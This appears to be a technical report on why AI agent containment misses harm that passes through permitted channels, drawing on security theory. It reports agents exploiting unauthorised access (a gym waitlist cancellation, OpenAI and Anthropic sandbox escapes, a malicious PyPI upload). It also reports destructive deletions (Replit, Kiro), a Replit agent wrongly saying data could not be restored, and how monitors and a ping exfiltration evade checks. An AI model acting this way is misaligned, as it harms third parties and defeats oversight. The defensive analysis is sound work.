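# When AI containment guards one layer and harm passes through another

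## What it means for containment and harm to sit at different layers

In AI safety, containment means restricting what an AI system can reach and do, to limit the damage from its errors or from an attacker's misuse of it. Engineers contain AI systems with tools they also use on other untrusted software, such as isolated virtual computers, filtered network connections, and passwords and keys that open only certain services. Each tool acts on one kind of event. A network filter, for example, allows or blocks connections. The harm is usually an event of another kind, such as a payment to the wrong supplier or a lost place in a queue. A connection carrying a fraudulent payment can look exactly like one carrying a proper payment, so the filter can work as designed and still let the fraudulent payment through.

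A small incident in Australia is a simple example of the problem. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that a man named Andrew had asked an AI assistant to book his gym classes, and that the assistant had removed a stranger from a waitlist. The assistant was an agent, an AI model that runs in a loop and calls tools to act on files, services or other systems. In a tool call, the model produces a structured request and the software around it carries the request out, for example by sending an email, running a program or cancelling a booking. Andrew's agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that supplies the loop and the tools, with Anthropic's Claude as the model.

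The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* retells the ABC's story in detail. The agent first found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew, who was fourth on the waitlist for a class that week, asked whether it could move him to the top. It replied that it had tested a cancellation on the person in first place, that the cancellation had gone through, and that Andrew was now third. He told it to undo the change, but it could not, and the stranger would have to rejoin at the back of the queue. By the agent's account, the gym's API (application programming interface, the set of requests that the booking software accepts from other programs) refused requests to book or join a waitlist on another customer's behalf with a "403 Forbidden" error, and only cancellation requests lacked that check.

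Accounts differ on whether the first cancellation came before or after Andrew's request. The Next Web puts it before he asked for anything, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* and Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, put it after. *AI Genie in the Wild*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes an ABC passage that fits either version, because Andrew asks and the agent then reports a cancellation it has already made. The order matters for blame. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had in effect asked for something no legitimate feature could provide. But the order doesn't change which layer the harm passed through, since the same cancellation request reached the same software either way.

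The evidence is also thinner than the coverage suggests. The technical diagnosis comes from the agent's messages to Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, and the booking-software company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. Still, the flaw the agent described is ordinary, and nothing in the story requires an unusual explanation.

### One cancellation at four layers

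A layer here means a level at which people can describe and control a system, such as system calls, network connections, API requests, business records or human decisions. Andrew's cancellation was a single event that can be described at each of these layers. The reporting covers only the upper ones, the API call and the lost place. Nobody has published logs from Andrew's computer or his network, so the first two descriptions below illustrate how a request like this normally travels.

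The program that runs the agent opens a connection and sends data through it by making a few system calls, which are requests to the core of the operating system. Web browsers make the same calls all the time. A monitor at the operating system layer would record an ordinary process, a destination address and the number of bytes sent.

On the network, those bytes travel to the host that runs the gym's booking service. The connection is almost certainly encrypted, as most web traffic now is, so a filter between Andrew and the gym could identify the host but could not read the request. Contacting that host would not look suspicious, because the agent had to contact it to do anything Andrew wanted.

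The reported facts begin at the API layer. The agent sent a call named cancelReservation, and the booking software accepted it, so the call must have been well formed. The agent presumably also presented a credential, such as a password, key or token, to prove on whose behalf it was acting. None of the reports identifies the credential. The refusals on the other two calls suggest that the software could identify the account a request came from and compare it with the account the request would affect. It skipped this comparison for cancellations.

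The last layer is the gym's own records, where one customer's reservation disappeared and the people behind that customer moved up. The published accounts identify the customer only by the user identifier that the agent passed on to Andrew, a string of letters and digits, and nobody seems to have told the customer what happened.

Suppose Andrew had asked the agent to cancel his own reservation instead. The operating system would have handled the same sort of process, and the network would have carried the same sort of connection to the same host. The API call would have had the same name and probably the same form, with a different identifier. The actual cancellation was wrong because the reservation didn't belong to the account making the request, and that mismatch doesn't appear in a system call or a network address.

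An enforcement point is where a check allows or blocks an action. The point of harm is where the damaging change happens, in this case the gym's waitlist. A layer mismatch arises when a check works as designed but cannot distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones, because the difference between them exists only at another layer. A system-call monitor or network filter around Andrew's agent would have had this mismatch.

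The accounts do not describe any such monitor or filter, so Andrew may not have had one. His case therefore shows what a sandbox would have let through, rather than how an actual sandbox failed.

### Three failures that pass for escape

The gym booking and two much larger incidents from the same summer have different causes, and only the gym booking is a clear example of a layer mismatch. News coverage tends to group all three as cases of AI that has gone rogue or escaped. The Next Web calls the gym case "the same failure" on the scale of one person's Friday morning.

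In OpenAI's case, models broke through a boundary that OpenAI had put between them and the internet. The company runs many of its tests in sandboxes, isolated environments where software can reach the outside world only by routes the operator leaves open. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes them as virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions. In July 2026, during tests of hacking ability, several models in sandboxes without internet access exploited software flaws to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models and datasets.

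After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration. The models' prompt stated that they had no internet access, but their machines did, and neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that supplied the test environment had noticed. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models exploited a new vulnerability, whereas its own used a connection that was already open.

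In both of those cases, the operator meant internet access to be blocked. Andrew, however, meant his agent's connection to the gym to be open, since the agent could not book anything without it. Such a connection is a permitted channel, a route out of the containment that someone leaves open on purpose because the system needs it to do its work. From here on, this report covers cases where the boundary holds and the harm goes through a permitted channel.

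The difference affects which repairs work. OpenAI could fix the flaws that its models had used and restrict internet access further. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path before a test begins among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. Both measures strengthen containment. Stronger containment would have changed nothing for Andrew's agent unless it also blocked the access the agent used to book gym sessions, which would have ended the bookings along with the risk.

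Axios instead groups the cases together because in each one an agent met an obstacle and kept looking for a way past it. That may well be an accurate account of how the agents behaved, but it is a poor guide to which control was missing.

Real incidents also mix these failures, often within hours. OpenAI deliberately let its sandboxes reach one internal service, a store of software packages, because models need to install software to do their tasks. The agents wrote files into the store for other agents to read, using it as a message board. They also exploited a flaw in the store to make it send requests to the internet for them. They had reached the store through a permitted channel, then broke a boundary to get from there to the internet.

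One of Anthropic's incidents also looks different depending on whose defences are considered. A Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. For Anthropic, this was again the unguarded route. But one of the 15 systems belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs new packages to inspect them, so for that company the package arrived through a permitted channel in ordinary use.

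The gym case is also mixed. For the booking company, the missing check was an unguarded route into its own records. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, responded partly by telling online services to expect agents that find and exploit vulnerabilities quickly. The harm went through a permitted channel only from the perspective of whoever is containing the agent. So the sorting works best when applied to each step separately, with the boundary and its owner named, and works badly when applied to a whole incident.

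### Containment and authority

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, separates the gym booking from that summer's other incidents by distinguishing containment from authority (CoSAI, 2026). Containment determines whether an agent can reach a resource, and authority determines what the agent may do once it has access. On this reading, the gym agent never escaped anything. Its authority specified which part of the API it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI does not regard the larger incidents as mostly breakouts either, because in most of the cases it lists, the agents used network access that someone had given them, deliberately or by mistake.

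The concern is much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder used an airline's booking system as their first example. A human reservation agent might have authority to make bookings and to cancel them for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent might also print the passenger list for his flights. Both people can reach the system, but they have different permissions in it. Saltzer and Schroeder also pointed out that the biggest complication in a shared system is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

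The same paper sets out the principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." A reference monitor does this checking. It compares each request with a policy, and the programs it controls cannot bypass or alter the monitor. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, specifies a monitor that is tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for complete analysis and testing.

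The gym's software broke this principle because it didn't check authority for one of the three kinds of request that could change its records of who had a place. Suppose Andrew had put a flawless reference monitor between the agent and the internet, with a policy listing the API calls that the agent may make. Cancelling is a normal part of managing bookings, so the list would probably include it. The monitor would then check every request, and the agent could not tamper with it, but it would still approve the removal of the stranger. Complete mediation guarantees that every request is checked, but not that the check concerns the right thing. CoSAI makes the same point, noting that a monitor that decides only whether an agent may call an endpoint (one address or function in an API) still permits the gym cancellation.

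CoSAI's companion paper, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), bases authorisation decisions on four elements: the principal (who is acting, and for whom), the action, the resource, and conditions such as time or risk. For the gym, the principal is an agent acting for Andrew, the action is to cancel, and the resource is one particular reservation. A policy that only controls access to the endpoint specifies the principal and the action but not the resource, so it doesn't check whether the reservation belongs to Andrew or, as in this case, to a stranger.

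No boundary that let the gym agent book and cancel classes for Andrew could have prevented this cancellation just by limiting what the agent could access. CoSAI goes further than the argument requires and writes that no isolation boundary would have stopped the agent. That is an overstatement, because cutting the agent off from the booking service would have stopped it, though the agent then could not have done its task.

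Saltzer and Schroeder warned that designers who focus only on protection mechanisms, especially those that no attacker could defeat even in principle, can come to trust the whole system more than it deserves. An unbreakable sandbox around a booking agent would be one such mechanism.

The person running an agent cannot always add the missing check. CoSAI tells enterprises to enforce policy at the final tool, API or data system as well as at the gateway. An enterprise can do this if its agent works on its own invoices and its own payment system. Andrew could not, because he controlled the agent but the gym's supplier controlled the only software that held both the request and the name of the reservation's owner. ASD likewise gives users and developers different advice. It tells individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to review what they do, particularly where other people's services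 are involved, and it tells the developers of online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and to authenticate their users properly.

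## Why a check cannot stop what it cannot distinguish

A check on the name of the gym agent's API call could not have told the stranger's cancellation apart from one of Andrew's own, and the same argument applies more generally.

A check decides whether to allow or block an action, such as a connection, a tool call or a file upload, by applying a rule to the information it receives about that action. If it receives the same information about a harmful action and a harmless one, the rule gives the same decision for both. The check therefore either allows the harmful action or blocks the harmless one.

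This limit applies however the rule works, whether it is a list of approved addresses, a statistical classifier or a very capable AI model. Adding randomness doesn't help either. A rule that blocks at random with probability p blocks the harmless action with probability p and misses the harmful one with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. The information available to the check can include earlier actions as well as the current one, but a check that covers only one run of an agent still misses harm spread over several runs.

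The argument alone doesn't show how often such pairs occur or how serious the mistakes are. A check that confuses a few rare actions may still be worth having.

### What the mistakes cost

Suppose a company's network filter lets staff and agents upload files to one approved storage host. On an ordinary day 10,000 uploads go there, and 5 of them are thefts. The filter has only the name of the host to go on, which is the same for all 10,000. Suppose also that each lawful upload it blocks costs the company $2 in lost time. (The figures are invented.)

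Blocking everything stops the 5 thefts but also 9,995 lawful uploads, at a cost of $19,990 a day. If a theft costs $1,000, allowing everything loses only $5,000, so the company should leave the host open. If a theft costs $20,000, allowing everything loses $100,000, so blocking is much cheaper. The two policies break even at $3,998 a theft. Blocking a random half of the uploads costs half of the $19,990 plus half of the theft losses, which is never less than the cheaper of the two policies.

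The company can therefore choose which mistake to make, but it needs more information to make fewer mistakes. Suppose the filter could also read the destination account at the storage host. If every lawful upload goes to the company's own account and every theft goes to a thief's account, a rule that allows only the company's account stops all 5 thefts and blocks nothing else. If 100 lawful uploads a day go to clients' accounts instead, the same rule blocks them and costs $200 a day, still far less than either extreme. But a thief could upload to the company's own account and then share the file with an outsider. The account would then be the same for thefts and lawful uploads, and only the sharing settings would differ.

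A filter can often use a partial clue, such as file size. Suppose 4 of the 5 thefts and 500 of the lawful uploads are larger than a gigabyte. Blocking large files costs $1,000 in lost time and misses one theft. If each theft costs $1,000, the total is $2,000, which is less than the cost of allowing everything. If each theft costs $20,000, the total is $21,000, slightly more than the cost of blocking everything. A thief who learns the rule can also evade it by splitting the file into smaller pieces.

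### Having the information and using it

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a general version of this for guardrails that inspect an agent's tool calls. For any given information, each rate of missed violations has a lowest achievable rate of false blocks. These pairs of rates form a frontier that no rule or combination of rules using the same information can beat. The best rule blocks an action when its observed features are sufficiently more likely in a violation than in a permitted action. For the filter that has only the host name, the features are equally likely in both, so no rule does better than blocking at random. Finer information never makes the frontier worse, but improves it only if it helps distinguish violations from permitted actions. The theorem covers single decisions in which blocking doesn't change what comes next, and Ray treats agents that react to a block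 separately.

Ray also tested whether AI judges could use the missing information once they had it. The test used 123 task plans from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that face hostile text. For each plan, Ray made two versions of the tool call it led up to. The action and the wording of the instruction were identical byte for byte, but the instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output in the other. The second version resembles a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in data that an agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction.

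A judge that sees only the action must score 0.5 on this test, which is chance, because the action is the same in both versions. When the judges also saw the source of the instruction, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.967 out of 1, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.561, and a half-billion-parameter model stayed at 0.500. The judges needed the source to beat chance, but the two smaller models gained little or nothing from it. The test isolates a single clue in artificial pairs, so it does not measure how accurate these models would be in ordinary use.

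A poor judge can still stop attacks if it blocks enough. In live runs of 949 episodes, a gate built on a 3-billion-parameter model cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78 percent of the agent's calls. The share of tasks completed fell from about 25 to 18 percent. This outcome is close to that of blocking every upload.

Some checks fail for a different reason, even with full information. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers guards that read a program's complete text before it runs. No algorithm can decide from that text, for every possible program, whether the program will ever perform a given harmful action. The paper proves that a monitor watching the program run can exactly enforce a ban on specified actions if it observes every action and can stop each one. But the harmful actions must have different names from the harmless ones,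 and in the gym's software they did not.

A check must also be able to stop the action. In control theory, a supervisor is a device that restricts a machine by switching off some of its events. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) gives the standard result that a supervisor can produce exactly the specified behaviour if and only if the specification is observable and controllable. Roughly, observable means that histories that look the same to the supervisor never require different decisions, and controllable means that the supervisor never has to prevent an event it cannot switch off. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) applies the same two conditions to safeguards on AI systems. A bank statement may identify a fraudulent transfer perfectly well, but it fails the second condition because it arrives after the money has gone.

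### Lampson's confinement problem

The worry about outputs that cannot simply be closed is more than fifty years old. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service, on confidential data. Existing methods could stop the service from reading the customer's other files. But the service could still pass the data it had been given to the service's owner, and the customer would usually see no sign of it.

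Lampson sorted leaks by the channel they use. Storage channels are files and other storage that the service can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs that belong to the job, such as the bill, which must also go to the service's owner. Covert channels were never intended to carry information. For example, a service can vary the load it puts on the computer, and another program can measure the effect.

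The bill is the closest of these to a permitted channel. A service could charge $41.07 or $41.08 depending on one bit of the customer's data. Both are ordinary bills, and a customer who cannot work out the correct charge has no reason to reject either. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would need stronger measures.

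In his solution, masking, the customer sets the amount of the bill and the service can refuse the job, much as with a purchase order. The service therefore cannot hide a message in the amount, and nobody has to recognise a bad bill. In the notation above, o(x) still equals o(y), but the service can no longer choose between x and y. The same principle applies to covert channels, where the operating system might have to slow the program down or generate spurious disk activity. Lampson noted that this could take a lot of time and computing resources, and that a customer willing to accept some leakage could limit its rate instead.

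Total isolation, where the program may not call any other program, would also prevent leaks, but Lampson called it "quite impractical". Full masking is similarly impractical for agents, because people use agents to make choices for them. If Andrew had fixed every field of every request in advance, he would have done most of the booking himself. Partial masking is more realistic. A company could fix the account that receives a payment and let its agent write only the covering note.

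Lampson dealt only with leaks, whereas the harm at the gym was a change to somebody's record. His reasoning still applies, because a request that the customer has to allow can delete information as easily as reveal it.

### The end-to-end argument

Lampson's note explains why a necessary channel remains dangerous, and a later paper on network design helps show where to put the check. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that a communication network cannot provide some functions completely and correctly without the knowledge and help of the applications at its two ends.

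Their main example is careful file transfer. A program on computer A reads a file from disk, the network carries it in packets, and a program on computer B writes it to another disk. Either disk might be faulty, the software might miscopy the data, the network might lose or alter a packet, or one of the computers might crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network would eliminate only one of these dangers.

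The remedy is to store a checksum, a short value calculated from the file's contents, with the original. After the transfer, B reads its copy back from disk, recalculates the checksum and sends it to A for comparison. If the two differ, the program repeats the transfer. The comparison catches damage from any step because it tests the result the user wants, a correct file on B's disk.

A network at M.I.T. lacked such a check. It verified a checksum each time a packet travelled from one gateway computer to the next, and application programmers assumed that this made transfers reliable. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data in its memory. This corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings. The checksums worked as designed, but they covered only the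 trip between gateways, and the damage happened inside one.

The paper's discussion of duplicate messages is even closer to the indistinguishability argument. If a network accidentally duplicates a packet, it can discard the extra copy. But if an application resends a request because the reply is slow, the two requests look like different messages to the network, and only the application can recognise the second as a repeat.

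In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to data that leaves an AI agent. Normally the endpoint, here the agent, would do the checking. But an attacker can manipulate the agent, so they place the check outside it, where all outgoing traffic must pass. They are right that an agent shouldn't be the only guard on its own leaks. They also write that a check in this position leaves no part of the job to be done elsewhere, which is true only if the outgoing request contains everything needed to judge it. In the gym case it did not, because the record of who owned the reservation was at the other end of the connection.

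File transfer also differs from containment in that a failed transfer does little harm, because the program can send the file again. Andrew's agent could not restore the stranger's place, and a company may never recover a payment. A check meant to prevent harm therefore has to come just before the change takes effect, rather than afterwards as in file transfer.

### The semantic gap

A policy often refers to things that do not exist at the layer that enforces it. Computer scientists call this mismatch a semantic gap. The classic case is a monitor outside a virtual machine. It has access to the machine's raw memory and must determine which files and processes the bytes represent. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) describes similar mismatches elsewhere, such as when a web application treats input as plain text and passes it to another program that interprets it as commands.

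*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, identifies the gap as one of the central difficulties in securing agents. It argues that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats a program, and enforce security rules in the software around it. Training models to resist manipulation helps, but the paper argues that persistent attackers keep getting past such defences. Rules outside the model should also apply whether a forbidden action results from an attack, an error or a misaligned objective.

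That still leaves open which layer should enforce the rules. In an ordinary computer, each layer makes the decisions it has the information to make. The kernel, the core of the operating system, can control which files a browser may write. The browser decides which cookies, the small pieces of data that websites use to recognise visitors, go to which site. The kernel couldn't easily control where cookies go, because it does not work with cookies or websites. Agents turn a broad request straight into commands, API calls and clicks, and the paper argues that they lack intermediate layers where a rule about, say, sensitive data would have a clear meaning.

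One of the 11 attacks the paper analyses used ping, a common tool for testing whether another computer responds. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not before running ping. Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent include secrets in the address that ping looked up, and the lookup carried them to the attacker. A rule based only on the command's name could not distinguish this use of ping from any other.

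The paper calls for software that translates policies from everyday language into formal rules, with a way to verify the translation, so that a predictable monitor can apply them. It acknowledges that natural language is ambiguous and that any automatic test of the translation will itself be uncertain. But even a perfect translation may not be enough. "Cancel only my own bookings" is easy to write as a formal rule, but the monitor can't apply it without information about which bookings are Andrew's.

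The semantic gap would remain even if the containment boundary held perfectly. Sceptics raise a separate objection, that a sufficiently capable model will eventually break any containment. The paper replies that OpenAI's incident exposed indirect routes through a shared service that nobody had properly controlled, and that this does not make containment ineffective in principle. This is a fair answer to that objection, though the paper admits that building a containment boundary around large, general-purpose services is hard.

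### Meaning and resistance to bypass

A check at a higher layer can use more of the meaning of what it inspects, but a check that runs close to an attacker is easier to attack. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) describes this trade-off for software that looks for signs of a break-in. A detector on the computer has an excellent view of its files and processes, but an intruder who takes over the computer can blind it or make it report misleading data. A detector on the network is much harder to tamper with, but it can inspect only the traffic.

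Garfinkel and Rosenblum tried to get both advantages by running the computer as a virtual machine and inspecting its memory from outside. Their detector interpreted the memory using knowledge of how the operating system arranges its data, and they acknowledged that an intruder who changed the arrangement could mislead it. A later survey, *SoK* (Jain, Baig and colleagues, 2014), found that much of the progress on such tools had come from once again trusting the monitored operating system, which the tools were supposed to distrust.

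The same trade-off appears with agents. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an operating system built for agents, notes that a prompt injection inside a tool's reply breaks no rule about system calls, because it is well-formed data. Writing a file also looks normal, even if the content came from a memory that an attacker had poisoned. Checks inside the agent's own software can inspect the settings of a tool call, but the tool may start another process that does more than those settings suggest. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, similarly describes kernel monitoring as hard to evade and good at enforcing fixed bans on addresses, files or system calls, but lacking the user's original request and the session's history. Both favour combining information from high and low layers.

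Some high-layer checks are difficult to bypass. The difficulty depends mainly on whether the software being controlled can alter the check or reach the resource another way. Kernel checks usually prevent both, because every program on the computer depends on the kernel. A guardrail inside the agent's own process may do little to prevent either. But the gym's booking software ran on computers that Andrew's agent did not control, and the agent had no other known way to change the waitlist, so an ownership check there would have been difficult to avoid.

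### What the lower checks are still for

The end-to-end argument supports putting a check near the point of harm, but checks at lower layers are still useful. Saltzer and colleagues considered a network that loses one message in a hundred. If losses are independent, a file of 100 messages arrives complete about 37 percent of the time. A program that checked only the finished file would have to send a file of 1,000 messages about 23,000 times, on average, before it arrived complete. A more reliable network makes the transfer practical, but the network needn't be perfect, because the final check catches whatever errors remain.

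Lower checks reduce the work left for higher checks in containment too. The filter that allows uploads to only one host prevents thefts through every other host, so the company needs an account check at just one service. Lower checks also prevent an agent from bypassing the higher check. An ownership check in booking software doesn't protect reservations if an agent can write directly to the database behind it. A network rule that lets only the booking software connect to the database closes that route, even though the rule has no information about who owns a reservation.

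Saltzer and colleagues describe a similar division of labour for encryption. Applications should encrypt their own messages because they can then manage the keys and verify that a message is genuine. The network may also encrypt all data entering it, so that a misbehaving program cannot deliberately send unprotected data. They say that neither use can fully replace the other.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" warns that its argument is a guideline, and that applying it requires care in identifying the ends. In a live phone call, the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a word, so a short gap in the sound is better than a delay while the network repairs it. Someone listening to a recorded message can't ask, so accuracy matters more than delay. For an agent, the relevant end depends on the harm in question. An agent that books classes, stores files and pays invoices may have one end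 in a gym's waitlist, another in a storage account and a third in a bank's ledger.

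## Kernel and virtual-machine isolation

A program needs system calls to do almost anything beyond computing in its own memory. Agent sandboxes limit which calls the kernel accepts, or put a second kernel between the program and the host's kernel. The usual tools are system-call filters, containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines, which engineers often combine.

### How each tool restricts a program

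On Linux, a system-call filter is a short program that the kernel runs whenever the filtered process makes a system call. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter receives the call's identifying number and arguments. It returns a decision, such as allowing the call, refusing it with an error or killing the process. Any program the process starts runs under the same filter.

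The filter cannot read the program's memory. When a program opens a file, it passes the kernel the memory address of the file's name, so the filter receives only that address. This restriction is deliberate. If a filter could read the name, another part of the program might change it after the check but before the kernel used it. A filter can therefore ban opening files altogether, but it can't ban opening one particular file. The kernel's developers write that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox", and they recommend other mechanisms for rules about a program's behaviour or the flow of information.

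A container restricts what a process can find. Docker, a widely used container platform, uses a kernel feature called namespaces to give each container its own process list and network stack. Each container also has its own file system, which includes a folder from the host computer only if the operator mounts it, making it available inside the container. Other kernel features cap the container's memory and processor time and remove many powers from its administrator account.

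Docker's default filter blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls, including those that reboot the computer, change its clock or load new code into its kernel. The filter allows ordinary network connections because so many programs need them, but it blocks a few rare kinds. Docker blocks one of these because of a kernel flaw catalogued in 2026 that let a program gain extra privileges inside its container.

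Every container on a computer shares the same kernel, so a program that exploits a serious flaw in a permitted system call can take over the host and then reach other customers' containers. An operator can also undo the isolation by mistake, for example by letting a Docker container mount the host's entire file system, which allows the container to change any file on it.

gVisor, an open-source sandbox, reduces the first risk by adding a second kernel. This kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and has its own version of Linux's system calls. If a sandboxed program asks for its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table, and the host kernel receives no request. For other tasks the Sentry makes a limited set of calls to the host, but it never passes the program's own calls through. The gVisor developers therefore expect an attacker to need two exploits, one for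 the Sentry and one for the host kernel, which share no code.

A full virtual machine also has its own kernel, running on simulated hardware. A program called a hypervisor manages the machine and controls what it can reach on the host. This isolation is strong, but each machine must boot a complete operating system and reserve memory for it. gVisor's *Security Model* cautions that a virtual machine isn't necessarily safer, because the code that simulates hardware can have flaws of its own.

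These tools prevent serious harm. An agent in a container with only a project folder mounted can't read its owner's tax returns or saved passwords elsewhere on the disk. Filters make it harder to tamper with the host, and a second kernel protects the host and its other tenants even from many kernel flaws. But none of the tools restricts what a program does with access the operator meant to give it. The gVisor developers list this among the things gVisor does not protect against.

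### A cloud deletion in system calls

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lets customers delete a database with a single web request. The sample request on AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* reference page contains the names of the action and the database, a signature made with the customer's key, and a setting that skips the final backup. AWS cannot cancel the deletion once it begins and, by default, also deletes the automated backups.

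Suppose a company has two databases, shop-test and shop-live, and asks an agent to delete the first. The agent runs AWS's command-line program, which would produce roughly these system calls on Linux:

1. The agent's software starts the program with execve.
2. The program reads its settings and the company's key with openat and read.
3. It opens a connection to AWS's database service with socket and connect.
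4. It writes the request, signs it and encrypts it in its own memory, which needs no system call.
5. It hands the encrypted bytes to the kernel with write.
6. It collects the reply with read, and exits.

If the agent deletes shop-live instead, the list stays the same. The connection goes to the same host, which serves all the company's databases in that region, and the number of encrypted bytes is the same because the two names are equally long. At step 5, the filter receives the number for write, a number for the connection, a memory address and a byte count, none of which distinguishes a routine clean-up from the loss of the company's orders.

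Some kernel monitors could do better at step 1 than a seccomp filter, because they can read the program's command line, which includes the database's name. But if the agent sends the same request from a script it has written, the name may not appear on any command line. The monitor would also need a list of live databases.

The calls that destroy the data run on Amazon's computers, outside any sandbox around the agent. When the files are on the same machine as the agent, deleting one requires a system call to the kernel, so a sandbox can treat deletion differently from writing. Anthropic, for example, offers a mode for mounted folders that permits reading and writing but not deletion. Because this mode distinguishes only between types of operation, an agent that can write to a file can presumably still overwrite everything in it.

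A published example from April 2026 closely resembles the trace. An agent deleted a customer's live data at Railway, a cloud hosting company, by sending one authenticated request with curl, a common command-line tool. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company's software handled the request as it would one from an automated deployment script. The agent had found the access token in a file on the user's disk. A sandbox that hid that file would have prevented this deletion, unless the file was in a folder the agent needed for its work.

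### The Replit and Kiro deletions

Replit is an online service where people build software by giving instructions to an agent. In July 2025 its agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. By Lemkin's account, the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", a ban on changes to live systems. The agent then told him restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it manually.

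When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a model generated it when asked for an explanation, and the same agent had just been wrong about the recovery. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a more useful description: "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database." He called this unacceptable and wrote that it should never be possible.

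It was possible because of how Replit had arranged its databases. In an announcement listed by the aggregator PulseAugur, the company wrote that its apps had until then used one database for both development and live customer data. The agent had to change that database to build the app, and the freeze, whatever its form, did not remove the agent's access.

Masad responded with separate databases for development and live use, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now prevents the agent from modifying the live database and gives it a read-only copy. Apps still find their database through a setting called DATABASE_URL, which now has one value during development and another in the published app. The same code, making the same kinds of system calls, therefore changes a different database depending on where it runs.

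The agent's work can still affect live data through publishing, which applies changes in the development database's structure to the live database. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when publishing, the live data in that column is lost. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the protection depends on whether the user understands the warning.

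Stronger isolation would not have helped Lemkin. Plushcap's *Defense in Depth*, a summary of a later Replit post, says that Replit runs development environments in hardened Linux containers and is moving towards small virtual machines. That move should protect customers from one another, but Lemkin's agent deleted his data through a connection it was supposed to have.

The second case is a December 2025 outage of Amazon's AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report in which unnamed Amazon employees said that Kiro, the company's coding agent, caused the 13-hour outage in parts of mainland China when it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro normally needs approval from two people before it makes changes, but here it had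 its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

Amazon disputes much of this. It attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says someone had misconfigured the role that set the work's permissions, and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. According to Amazon, the event was brief, affected only one service in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It also calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false". It has still introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

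The two explanations are compatible. The misconfigured role made the deletion possible, and Kiro chose to carry it out. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error but points out that an AI agent made this one. Amazon's account is a better guide to what to repair, since a correct role would also have stopped a careless engineer. But it offers little evidence on whether an agent is more likely than an engineer to delete a whole environment to fix something in it.

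Amazon never intended the role to allow so much, so from its perspective this was partly an unguarded route. That makes no difference to a kernel sandbox, because AWS checks a role's permissions on its own servers, and a request made under an overly broad role produces the same system calls as one made under a proper role. Neither company has suggested that its agent escaped from a sandbox.

### Linking the model's words to kernel events

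If the kernel's records don't show why an agent took an action, a monitor might find the reason in the agent's conversation with its model. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that records both the kernel activity and the conversation. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, verified programs inside the kernel.

AgentSight attaches one set of probes to functions in common encryption libraries such as OpenSSL, where they copy the prompts and the model's replies in readable form. Another set records kernel events, such as starting a program, opening a file or making a connection. To limit the volume, AgentSight tracks every process that the agent starts, directly or indirectly, and discards events from the rest of the computer.

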